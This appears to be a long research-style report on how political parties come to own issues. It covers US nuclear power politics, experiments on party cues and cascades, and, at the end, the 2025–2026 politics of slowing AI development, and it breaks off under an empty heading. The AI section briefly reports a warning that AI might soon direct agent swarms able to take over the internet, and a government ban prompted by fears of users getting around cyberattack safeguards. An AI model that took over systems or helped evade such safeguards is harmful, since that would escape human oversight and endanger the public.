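Environmentalists who broke with their movement made the intellectual case for a change. Stewart Brand, whose *Whole Earth Catalog* was a handbook of the 1960s counterculture, argued for reactors in a 2009 book. The British columnist George Monbiot endorsed nuclear power days after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In 2013 the climate scientist James Hansen and three colleagues published an open letter asking environmental groups to drop their opposition. They argued that reactors emit no carbon dioxide while running, and that wind and solar power could not grow fast enough to replace coal and gas by themselves.

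Politicians in Washington had already begun to move closer on nuclear power. In 2005 President George W. Bush signed the Energy Policy Act, which had passed with votes from both parties and offered loan guarantees and other incentives for new plants. In 2010 President Obama announced loan guarantees for two reactors in Georgia, the first to begin construction in the United States in three decades. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey, running for president in 2019, said Democrats who opposed nuclear power were as bad as Republicans who denied climate change, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear energy revival fueled by growing embrace by the Left* (2026).

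The Democratic Party's 2020 platform endorsed "all zero-carbon technologies", including existing and advanced nuclear power. It was the first Democratic platform since 1972 to say anything positive about nuclear power, according to an article by the energy writer Robert Bryce, summarised in the American Nuclear Society's *After decades, Democrats' platform endorses nuclear energy* (2020). An Energy Department official once told Bryce why reactors struggled in Congress: "Democrats are pro-government and antinuclear. Republicans are pronuclear and anti-government." New reactors depend on federal loans, licences and insurance, so building them required Democrats to accept nuclear power, Republicans to accept government involvement, or both.

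The Democrats moved first. Their Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave nuclear power the same kind of tax credits as wind and solar. Every Republican in Congress voted against the law, so it is better evidence of a change among Democrats than of agreement between the parties, though Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear energy, told the Washington Examiner that this was when the parties agreed to help build new plants. Republicans followed in July 2025, when Trump signed a tax law that kept many of the nuclear incentives.

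Both parties supported the ADVANCE Act of 2024 from the start. It directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, to review new designs more efficiently and to study how companies could reuse the sites of old coal plants. Its lead author was Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from the coal state of West Virginia. Tom Carper of Delaware, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's environment committee, argued for it on climate grounds in the debate of 18 June (Congressional Record, 2024). He pointed out that reactors supply about a fifth of American electricity but nearly half of the country's clean energy.

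Ed Markey of Massachusetts, a Democrat who had written a book against nuclear proliferation in 1982, objected to a clause requiring the commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should "not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. Congress had split up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s to stop one agency from both promoting and regulating reactors, and Markey warned against turning its successor into a "Nuclear Retail Commission". Carper replied that the bill left the commission's duty to protect public safety unchanged. Markey also complained that the House had dropped $225 million for communities that lose a plant and $100 million to clean up contaminated tribal land.

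The Senate passed the ADVANCE Act by 88 votes to 2, with only Markey and Bernie Sanders against. The House had passed it by 393 to 13. These margins exaggerate the enthusiasm for the act, because the House had joined it to a popular bill funding fire departments, which Markey himself supported. But Elizabeth Warren, who had promised not to back new nuclear plants, also voted yes. Beyond Nuclear, which had campaigned against the act, admitted in *U.S. Senate passes pro-nuclear ADVANCE Act, 88 to 2* (2024) that "we lost — very badly".

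### Did voters follow?

Obama's support for nuclear power made almost no difference to Democratic voters' views at first. Gallup's *U.S. Support for Nuclear Power Climbs to New High of 62%* (2010) put them at 51 percent in favour just after he announced the loan guarantees, almost the same as the year before. The increase in public support over the previous three years had come mostly from Republicans. By 2016, after seven years under Obama, only 34 percent of Democrats were in favour.

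When the Democratic Party changed its platform in 2020, only 37 percent of Democrats in Pew's survey wanted more nuclear plants. Two years later, when President Biden was promoting nuclear power as part of his climate plan, Gallup's *Americans Divided on Nuclear Energy* (2022) still found that just 39 percent of Democrats favoured nuclear energy. The climate argument had fared worst with the people most worried about climate change. Among Americans who worried a great deal about it, 34 percent favoured nuclear energy, compared with 70 percent of those who worried only a little or not at all.

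Democratic leaders therefore moved well before most of their voters, although one set of polls suggests that voters had started moving earlier. ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2020, Vol. V* (2020) reported a notable rise in Democratic support between 2018 and 2020, to 56 percent, but its question followed a statement that reactors supply about a fifth of the country's electricity. Pew asked its question without such a statement and found 38 percent support among Democrats in 2016 and 37 percent in 2020.

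Most of the increase among Democrats came between 2020 and 2023, when their support rose by 13 points in Pew's surveys. Biden's message may have contributed, but it cannot explain why support rose by 14 points in the same period among Republicans, who had little reason to listen to him. The most likely common cause is the cost of energy, which also helped raise support for nuclear power in Sweden after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

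Gallup attributed the 2016 fall in support for nuclear power to cheap fuel, since there had been no serious accident anywhere for five years (Riffkin, 2016, *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy*). Republican support had dropped by 15 points in a year and Democratic support by 8. Oil generates very little American electricity, so people were probably responding to a general sense of how plentiful energy was rather than comparing the cost of power stations. If so, some of the recent gains in both parties could disappear when fuel becomes cheap again. Bisconti Research (2026), which has often polled for the nuclear industry, found in May that most people still held middle positions on nuclear power.

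### Data centres and the governors

Demand from data centres, which need large amounts of electricity at all hours to run AI systems, came too late to cause most of the change among Democratic voters. Technology companies made their first big commitments to nuclear power in 2024. By then Pew's figure for Democrats had reached 50 percent, and it rose only two more points by 2025. Data centres probably did more to change state policy, because governors have to make sure there is enough power.

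In one of the 2024 commitments, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart as the Crane Clean Energy Center. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) describes how several Democratic governors took up nuclear power over the following two years. Illinois, which banned new plants in 1987, allowed small reactors in 2023 and had lifted the rest of the ban by early 2026. New York closed the Indian Point plant near New York City in 2021, but Governor Kathy Hochul now wants five gigawatts of new nuclear capacity by 2040, roughly the output of five large reactors. In July 2026 Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey signed a law that gives regulators until mid-2028 to approve a project of more than one gigawatt.

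Many states were also struggling to add wind and solar power fast enough to meet their climate targets, and the Trump administration was cutting money for both while spending billions on reactors. Barry Rabe, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, told Tomich that the reactor money probably attracted governors such as J.B. Pritzker of Illinois. A Democratic state government's interests had come to match a Republican president's policy, although Trump's plan for ten new reactors has nothing to do with the climate.

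### Why the parties did not swap sides

Republican support for nuclear plants rose throughout Biden's presidency, even as Democrats began to subsidise them, but Republicans turned against other clean energy. The share of Republicans who told Pew that the country should give renewable sources priority over fossil fuels fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 28 percent in 2026.

One reason the parties moved closer is that Republicans had supported reactors for decades before Democratic leaders did, so the technology did not look like a Democratic project. Energi Media's *US support for nuclear power soars to highest level in a decade* links Republican support to energy independence, innovation and American leadership abroad. Democratic politicians came to support nuclear power because of climate change, so neither party had to accept the other's reasoning.

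For the parties to swap sides, a faction would also have had to be willing to change parties. Anti-vaccine activists could join Republicans who already resented mandates and Covid restrictions. But anti-nuclear activists distrusted the utilities and wanted stricter federal regulation, and Republican leaders shared neither view. Once Democratic leaders stopped listening to the anti-nuclear activists, they had no large party to turn to. Their remaining allies in the Senate were a few long-standing critics of nuclear power, such as Markey and Sanders.

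### What is left of the old opposition

The Democratic Party no longer warns the country about reactors, but its voters are still more afraid of them than Republicans are. In 2019, 69 percent of Republicans and 33 percent of Democrats told Gallup that nuclear plants were safe. The party now meets only one of the two parts of the definition of owning a risk.

Some environmental groups have also continued to oppose nuclear power. California's 1976 law against new plants was still in force in February 2026, which some observers blame on pressure from groups such as the Sierra Club. Valerie Gardner, who runs an investment fund for nuclear companies, told the Washington Examiner that these groups fear losing donors if they change their minds. She has an interest in saying so, but the Sierra Club's leaders did split over reactors in 1974, and a group whose members still disagree has good reason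 to avoid reopening the question.

Opposition to local plants has become more partisan. In 2006, 44 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats accepted a plant in their area, according to *Majority of Americans Support Use of Nuclear Energy* (Carroll, 2006). The samples were small enough for that gap to be chance. By March 2026, Republican acceptance had risen to 59 percent, while Democratic acceptance had barely changed, at about 40 percent. Women of both parties remain much more doubtful about nuclear power than men, and 67 percent of women opposed a local plant.

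Hochul and Sherrill will therefore have to find sites for reactors that many of their voters may not want nearby. If Democrats in New York and New Jersey resemble those in Gallup's national sample, about six in ten would oppose a plant in their area.

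## Experiments on whether early movers decide which side a party takes

Researchers cannot rerun Sweden in 1973 with a different party turning against reactors first, but they can run similar tests on a small scale. Some have told similar people different things about which party backs a policy, to see whether supporters follow their party regardless of the policy's content. Others have started several identical groups from scratch, to see whether the same party ends up on the same side each time.

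### Party labels on a welfare plan

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen, a psychologist then at Yale, described four experiments on American students. For the first, on welfare, he recruited 48 committed liberals and 31 committed conservatives who felt strongly about the subject. Each student read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. In one version, the plan gave a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and two years of college tuition. In the other, it gave $250 a month and partial insurance, with a lifetime limit of a year and a half. No real programme was as generous as the first or as harsh as the second. The report also said either that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

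The students rated the plan from 1 to 7. Liberals gave it an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Neither group's ratings depended directly on whether the plan was generous or harsh. The students did not think they had followed their party. When Cohen asked what had shaped their opinions, they said the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government had mattered far more than what a typical Democrat or Republican believes.

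A later experiment in the series suggests how this happens. The party's position changed what people assumed about the facts of the policy and which moral values they thought it involved. For example, a Republican may think of a job training scheme as teaching people to help themselves if the party supports it, but as more government spending if the party opposes it.

The welfare experiment probably overstates the effect of a party label alone. Cohen had selected students with strong views, and the reports quoted politicians from both parties giving reasons for their positions. For example, one Republican said the plan did not undermine the work ethic, which gave conservatives an argument for supporting it. Students of both leanings also rated a Republican-backed plan higher when it was generous (4.94) than when it was harsh (3.70), which Cohen had not predicted. A party may be especially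 persuasive when its position surprises people, which would help explain why Republican activists accepted Nixon's price controls so quickly.

Cohen's results show that leaders could move their supporters to either side of an issue, even one as familiar as welfare. But Cohen chose the parties' positions, so the experiment cannot show how a party comes to take one side rather than the other.

### Hit songs in parallel worlds

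The method for studying that question came from research on popular music. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

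The download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. They also made success harder to predict, because a song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the site, which listed the songs by popularity. The researchers measured a song's appeal by how often people downloaded it when they could not see anyone else's choices. The most appealing songs still rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

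Unlike listeners to unknown songs, voters belong to rival groups, and they may avoid whatever the other side likes as well as copy their own. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of people who behave this way. In the model, if both groups start out evenly split between two choices, a few people changing their minds is enough to push the groups to opposite sides.

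### Ten worlds and twenty issues

Macy and colleagues applied the Music Lab method to political parties. They recruited 2,271 Americans, equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and assigned them at random to ten worlds. Each participant saw up to 20 statements, in random order, about issues that might become controversial, and said whether they agreed. The topics included robot lawyers, licences for jurors, a ban on cryptocurrencies and the use of genetic information. The researchers had pretested the statements and chosen ones on which people had few existing opinions and the parties hardly differed.

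In eight of the worlds, participants saw each statement in blue if Democrats who had already answered in that world were more likely than Republicans to agree with it, in red if Republicans were more likely to agree, and in purple if there was no difference. A line of text gave the same information. The program updated the color and text after each answer, showing which party was more likely to agree but not by how much. Participants in the other two worlds saw every statement in purple and learned nothing about anyone else's answers. No participant knew that other worlds existed.

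The signal made people more partisan. Participants gave the same answer as most of their party's earlier participants 62 percent of the time with the signal and 51 percent of the time, little better than chance, without it. The average gap between the parties was roughly 8 to 11 percentage points in the worlds without the signal and 21 to 29 points in the worlds with it, depending on how strongly people identified with their party. Without the signal, no single issue clearly divided the parties.

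On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more favourable than Republicans in some worlds and less favourable in others. In one world, a majority of Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character and a majority of Republicans rejected it, while in four other worlds the reverse happened. Between any two of the eight worlds, the party more likely to agree with a statement differed 49 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. Complete reversals, in which the majority in both parties switched, occurred 20 percent of the time.

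Each world also developed its own combination of party positions. In one, Republicans supported the statements on great books, obedience and petrol engines, while Democrats supported those on robot lawyers, licensed jurors and loyalty to one's group. A commentator who saw only that world could easily have explained the combination by conservatives' respect for tradition and liberals' openness to change. Overall, whether two opinions went together in one world explained only about 3 percent of the variation in whether they went together in another.

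The first few people to answer had a lot of influence. The gap between the parties among the first ten participants correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered after them in the same world. The correlation was almost as strong (0.65) when the researchers left out the first hundred people instead. The gap in the worlds without the signal was a worse predictor of what happened in the worlds with it.

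The article reports that weaker correlation as 0.18 in its main text and chart, but as 0.43 in a later passage comparing this experiment with a second one. It does not explain the difference. The square of 0.43 is almost exactly 0.18, so the lower figure may be a squared correlation (the share of variation in one measure that the other explains) with the wrong label. If so, and if 0.67 is an ordinary correlation, the first ten people still predicted the outcome better, but by much less than the comparison with 0.18 suggests.

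The design also favoured the early movers, because the researchers deliberately chose issues on which the parties barely differed, leaving little room for the issues' own appeal to affect the results. This is a fair way to study new controversies that mean nothing yet to either side, but it is less informative about a technology like nuclear power, which unions and their Democratic allies already linked to private companies and secretive officials in 1956.

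### When people had to explain their party's position

The second experiment, with 2,310 people, used the same statements and signal and another ten worlds, but presented the task as a game. After seeing a statement, participants chose ideology, history or popularity as the most plausible explanation for their party's position on it. They then predicted which party would be more likely to agree with the statement in a separate survey, with a chance to win $100 for correct predictions. They gave their own opinion last.

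Macy and colleagues expected the prize to make people pay more attention to the signal. Instead, 38 percent of predictions in the worlds with the signal went against it, and 88 percent of participants went against it at least once. People then tended to agree with their own predictions rather than with their party's earlier participants. The researchers think asking people to explain a party's position drew participants' attention to what the statement said.

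In this experiment, the issue itself mattered more than the first ten people. The table shows how strongly each correlated with the final gap between the parties.

| Predictor of the final gap | Survey | Prediction game |
|---|---|---|
| First ten participants in the same world | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gap in the worlds without the signal | 0.18 or 0.43 | 0.69 |

The parties still divided and still took different sides in different worlds, but less often. Macy and colleagues concluded that party divisions become unpredictable when social influence is stronger than an issue's own appeal. The paper's title and summary stress the unpredictability, and people who cite only the first experiment miss half of the finding.

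Some voters first encounter a new technology through a party's position on it, while others have to think about it themselves. A parent who first hears of a vaccine from a partisan broadcaster is like the survey's participants. A parent who has to decide, with a doctor present, whether to vaccinate a child is probably closer to the people playing the game.

### When either party can end up with an issue

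An example with numbers invented for this report shows how appeal and influence combine. Suppose half of all people would agree with a statement, but Democrats lean towards it by *a* points and Republicans lean away from it by *a* points. A signal that one party favours the statement raises agreement by *s* points in that party and lowers it by *s* points in the other.

If the signal shows Democrats favouring the statement, support is 50 + *a* + *s* among Democrats and 50 − *a* − *s* among Republicans, so Democrats lead by 2(*a* + *s*). If it shows Republicans favouring the statement, Democrats lead by 2(*a* − *s*). When *s* is larger than *a*, this lead is negative, so the signal has made Republicans more favourable and the issue can stay Republican. When *s* is smaller than *a*, Democrats remain more favourable despite the signal, which soon changes back.

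| | Weak leaning, strong signal (*a* = 4, *s* = 12) | Strong leaning, weak signal (*a* = 12, *s* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal says Democrats favour it | Democrats 66, Republicans 34 | Democrats 66, Republicans 34 |
| Signal says Republicans favour it | Democrats 42, Republicans 58 | Democrats 58, Republicans 42 |
| Sides that can last | Either | Democratic only |

In both cases, a poll taken after Democrats had adopted the issue would show the same 32-point gap. The size of a partisan gap therefore doesn't show whether each party could have taken the other's side. That depends on how far apart their supporters were before anyone gave a cue, which pollsters seldom measure. Sweden is a partial exception, because polls from 1974 suggest that *a* was close to zero for supporters of the Centre and the Social Democrats, who were soon far apart on nuclear power.

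The first case in the table resembles the average issue in Macy's survey. The gap without the signal was 8 to 11 points, which implies that *a* was at most about 4 to 6, since chance differences in small samples inflate such gaps. If each party ends up on a given side of an issue about half the time, the average gap with the signal should be about 2*s*, which puts *s* at roughly 10 to 15.

In the experiments, however, people answered in random order. The first people to speak about a real technology are usually activists or politicians who already care about it, often because of their side's values. Real early movers should therefore start an issue in the direction of its natural leaning more often than random ones do, even when *s* is large enough to allow the opposite.

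### Do cascades correct themselves?

An early lead may not last. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier studies in which researchers had made an option look more popular than an equally good or better rival. He found that the false lead was shrinking in all six. Such a lead can survive only if the share of people who choose the option is at least as large as the share who chose it before them.

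Suppose that 15 percent of people would choose an option if left alone, but that by chance 95 percent of the first group choose it. People in the next group weigh their own taste against the crowd's, and 55 percent choose it. If the groups are the same size, the total falls to 75 percent, so the third group feels less pressure and chooses the option less often still. The decline continues in later groups until the better alternative takes the lead.

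Even the psychologist Solomon Asch's famous conformity experiments of the 1950s fit this pattern. People judged which of several lines matched another in length after hearing the researcher's accomplices give an obviously wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer 37 percent of the time when the accomplices were unanimous, but 9 percent when one of them gave the right answer. If people made such choices one after another, they would soon return to the right answer.

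The Music Lab researchers had already seen false popularity partly correct itself in a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They secretly reversed the popularity counts, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered. Van de Rijt found that in all 20 pairs of songs where the reversal had favoured the worse song, that song's advantage shrank.

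Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment on seven choices, including pictures, pieces of music, fictional election candidates and environmental proposals. In each, the less popular option had won between 31 and 41 percent of the vote among people who saw no popularity figures. Van de Rijt gave that option a false lead of about 93 percent to 7 and let thousands of people choose. The lead disappeared in all seven cases, and the option that people preferred on their own ended up ahead.

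The result differed in one variation of the experiment, which showed people only the options that two earlier participants had chosen, so most never saw the unpopular one. The worse option kept its lead in two of the seven choices, the election and the environmental proposals. An early lead for a worse option can therefore last if it keeps people from hearing about the alternative, as could happen among voters who follow only their own party's news.

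Macy and colleagues knew of this criticism when they published. They compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants in each world and found that the worlds did not become more alike over time. They argued that Music Lab corrected itself because its counts changed with every download, so each person who picked an unpopular song made it look a little more popular to the next. Their own signal stayed red or blue until the other party took the lead. But each world had only about 230 people, and they accepted that the worlds might have converged if the experiment had continued.

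In *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), van de Rijt and three others later worked out when each side is right. They found that people often respond more to which option is ahead, even by a little, than to the size of its lead. The marginal majority effect, *M*, is the jump in support when an option moves from just behind to just ahead, and *d* is the difference in the two options' own appeal. They proved that the less appealing option can keep its lead whenever *M* is larger than *d*. For two parties in the worked example, *M* equals 2*s* and *d* equals 2*a*, so this condition is the same as the rule that *s* must exceed *a*.

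Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on three experiments, including Macy's survey and van de Rijt's seven choices. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial on 28 of the 29 questions where *M* was larger than *d*, and on 5 of the 26 where it was not. In van de Rijt's experiment, *M* was small and the options differed noticeably in appeal, so the false leads collapsed. In Macy's survey, *M* was large on nearly every issue and *d* was small. On 19 of the 20 issues, the party that was less favourable without the signal became the more favourable one in at least one world.

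That figure is higher than the 13 issues that Macy and colleagues reported, because they compared the eight worlds with one another. The newer count compares those worlds with the two that had no signal, and it includes leads of any size. The parties differed so little in the two worlds without a signal that chance could easily have decided which party looked less favourable, so 19 may overstate how often an issue went against a real leaning.

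The proof also gives a minimum probability that the less appealing option keeps its lead:

2(*M* − *d*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *d*)(1 − *d* + *M*) + 2*M*]

With a leaning of 4 points and a signal worth 12, *M* is 0.24 and *d* is 0.08, so the issue would settle with Republicans at least 19 percent of the time. If the signal is only slightly stronger than the leaning, this minimum is close to zero, so early movers can send an issue against its leaning but may rarely do so. The formula assumes that equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans have answered at every stage, which was only roughly true in Macy's survey.

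Like participants in Macy's survey, many voters know which party supports a policy, but few know what percentage of each party does. Gelastopoulos and colleagues point out that journalists, similarly, often report which candidate leads in the polls without giving the details. A party's reputation can therefore persist after its supporters' views change, much as the Swedish Centre Party was still known for opposing reactors long after its leaders had accepted them.

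### Hearing the arguments first

If early cues matter because people have nothing else to go on, information that arrives before the cue should weaken its effect. Kashner and Stalinski (2024) tested this on 851 American Republicans in *Preempting polarization*. They chose net neutrality, the principle that internet providers may not block, slow down or favour particular websites. Democratic leaders support it and Republican leaders oppose it, but most voters know little about it.

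Everyone in the experiment saw the same two sets of material. One described the parties' positions on net neutrality without discussing the policy's merits. The other consisted of videos giving arguments for and against the policy without mentioning the parties. Half the participants saw the parties' positions first, and half saw the videos first. After the videos, participants chose the argument they found more convincing and explained the choice in at least 20 words. Finally, each person decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to give to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a charity that campaigns for net neutrality.

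Republicans who watched the videos before learning their party's position gave away an average of 21.6 percent of the bonus, compared with 14.7 percent for those who learned the position first. The group that watched the videos first was also 16 percentage points more likely to choose an argument in favour of net neutrality. The difference in support was still there when the economists surveyed participants again several weeks later, disguising the survey's purpose. There was no such difference on two unrelated issues, voting by blockchain and carbon capture.

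In the same experiment on 841 Democrats, knowing the party's position had no detectable effect on donations, which rose by 1.5 points, but it made participants 7.6 points more likely to choose an argument in favour of net neutrality. Kashner and Stalinski suggest that Democrats may find it harder to ignore their party, or may already have supported net neutrality so strongly that the cue added little. They may also have felt less need to give money to a cause their party was already defending.

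The effect on Republicans was also small in money terms, at about three and a half cents a person. It still suggests that an early speaker can have a lasting influence without being partisan. Health officials who added the hepatitis B vaccine to school requirements before politicians had noticed it may have benefited from a similar effect, although no experiment has tested that case. But people have to receive neutral information and engage with it before they hear their party's position, and few voters write even 20 words about a policy by then.

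### Real leaders and real policies

A president's position is a stronger cue than strangers' survey answers. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* tested American voters on issues where Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position the researchers told them Trump held, especially those who knew little about politics and those who described themselves as strong Republicans or conservatives. This is close to Cohen's result, with a real leader and real statements. However, the study measured opinions only minutes after the cue.

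Arguments and facts also have some effect. Adam Berinsky, whose work on wartime opinion found that party cues mattered more than casualties, ran an experiment with 4,019 American adults about sending troops to defend South Korea. Support was 12 to 22 points higher when both parties favoured intervention than when both opposed it. Changing the stated reasons for intervening and the likely number of casualties moved support by 5 to 12 points. The cues had the larger effect, but participants read only a few sentences about the war and did not have to live with its consequences.

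New Zealand's two referendums on replacing its flag, in 2015 and 2016, provided a test outside the laboratory. The prime minister, John Key of the centre-right National Party, had promoted the change. Kashner and Stalinski cite a study by Satherley and others (2018) that followed the same voters before and after the issue became political. People moved towards their party leaders' positions, and some came to oppose what they had supported. The flag carried no physical risk and gave neither side's voters much to gain or lose, so there was little besides party cues to influence them. The reversals are also evidence against the idea that voters' first opinions are hard to change.

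The experiments could understate or overstate how much early movers influence real politics. Participants in Macy's worlds could not talk to each other, and no broadcaster or campaign repeated the signal for months, so real influence may be much stronger. But everyone in an experiment sees the cue, whereas most Republican voters seem to have missed Trump's order protecting glyphosate.

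## Who has taken sides on AI acceleration, 2021 to 2026

The acceleration claim is that AI systems are speeding up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and the mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. By 2026, AI companies were publishing measurements of the process, and the US president was arguing with their leaders about whether to slow down.

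### Three claims in one

People who argue about acceleration usually make three claims together: that AI is speeding up AI research, that this is dangerous, and that companies or governments should slow it down. A person can accept one without the others. An investor may believe the first and welcome it, and a senator may accept the danger but oppose slowing down unless China does too. Each claim can therefore become tied to a political side separately, just as the parties divided over compulsory vaccination before Covid but not over vaccine safety.

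OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) treats the facts, the danger and the remedy as separate claims. OpenAI wrote that coding agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", although people still set the priorities and judged the results. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The company said it did not know how to reach full self-improvement safely and could not assume that safety work would keep pace. It promised to slow or stop any work it could not make safe, and wanted companies to be legally required to track their progress publicly. It did not ask the whole industry to slow down, and it justified continuing partly on the grounds that automated researchers could also work on safety.

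On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a second report called *Research acceleration*, with new estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents were much better at watching training runs for problems (79 percent) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25 percent). The median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the agents.

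These figures support the factual claim, but they don't show how much faster AI is improving. OpenAI changed its method for the comparison, and warned that researchers may have given the agents different tasks in October than in March. In September it had written that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures, because computing power and the tasks agents do badly would limit it. OpenAI also sells the agents it was measuring. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, since it is hard to compare researchers working with and without AI fairly.

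### Who spoke, and when

The first prominent calls to slow AI came from outside the political parties. The table lists the main positions taken since then on the speed and regulation of AI. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) covers most of the president's positions, and *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes the December 2025 order.

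| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Elon Musk and many AI researchers, in an open letter | Laboratories should pause work on the most powerful systems for six months |
| May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, with others | Reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority |
| January 2025 | President Trump | Revokes President Biden's order on AI oversight |
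| July 2025 | Trump administration | Plans for faster innovation and less federal scrutiny |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future, an industry campaign fund | Light regulation under a single national law |
| October 2025 | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, with many scientists | Nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |
| December 2025 | Trump | Orders officials to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them |
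| January 2026 | Amodei | Democracies must move fast but carefully |
| June 2026 | Trump | Lets companies decide whether the government reviews new models |
| Early September 2026 | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | Companies should slow down voluntarily, and safety rules should be mandatory |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | Companies should slow down together, under standards that governments coordinate |
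| 13 September 2026 | Trump and his former AI adviser David Sacks | Reject the call |

The heads of the AI companies warned that AI could cause human extinction three years before they supported pacing its development. They signed the extinction statement in 2023 and went on building. In a January 2026 essay, summarised by Semafor, Amodei warned against both "doomerism" and complacency. By June, according to his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that the past few months had changed his mind. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He thought that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet.

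Before Anthropic's call for a slowdown, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 8 September that Pachocki of OpenAI hoped the industry would slow down. Amodei, by contrast, ran a company and asked his rivals to join him. Altman and Hassabis supported the call, and Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described the idea as gaining traction.

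Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported that he told journalists at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he blamed the warnings on "negative forces". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a strong and smart president", which Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*, treats as aimed at Amodei. He also called the warnings a hoax in a phone call to a conference where Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was on stage. Huang, whose company sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, had already dismissed the risks as overblown.

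Trump rejected the danger and the remedy, but he did not deny that AI was advancing quickly. His main argument was that the United States leads China and should keep its lead, which would matter little if progress were slow. Sacks did not deny that progress was fast either. He wrote that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough, he would support their decision to slow down, but that they should "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission. He suspected that they wanted rules that would hamper newer rivals, and that they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

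The administration has taken some AI dangers seriously. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against cyberattacks. It had to use export controls because no law dealt specifically with AI safety.

People who want a slowdown also disagree about how much to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic would take by itself. In one, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop, not just drive a little slower.

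### Populists and unions

Some Republicans disagree with Trump on AI. The technology industry wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* describes a growing split between the Republicans' populist wing and their Silicon Valley allies. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed the statement against superintelligence, as did Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a halt to building data centres.

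Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argued in March that Trump had sacrificed his populist credentials to please technology companies with his order against state AI laws. They thought local opposition to data centres, which included progressives and Trump voters, might become a national movement and divide his coalition. They also complained that few leaders in either party had taken a strong stand. Six months later, congressional leaders were saying that something should be done but had no firm plan. Trump had given Republican voters a clear cue on the slowdown, while Democratic voters had no equally prominent leader on the other side.

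Unions became involved over jobs. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit studios' use of AI, and won a contract that did. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, backed a California bill to require a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in 2023 and a similar bill in 2024. A union can make such demands without any opinion on whether AI is speeding up its own development, but workers who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to support a slower pace.

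### What voters think

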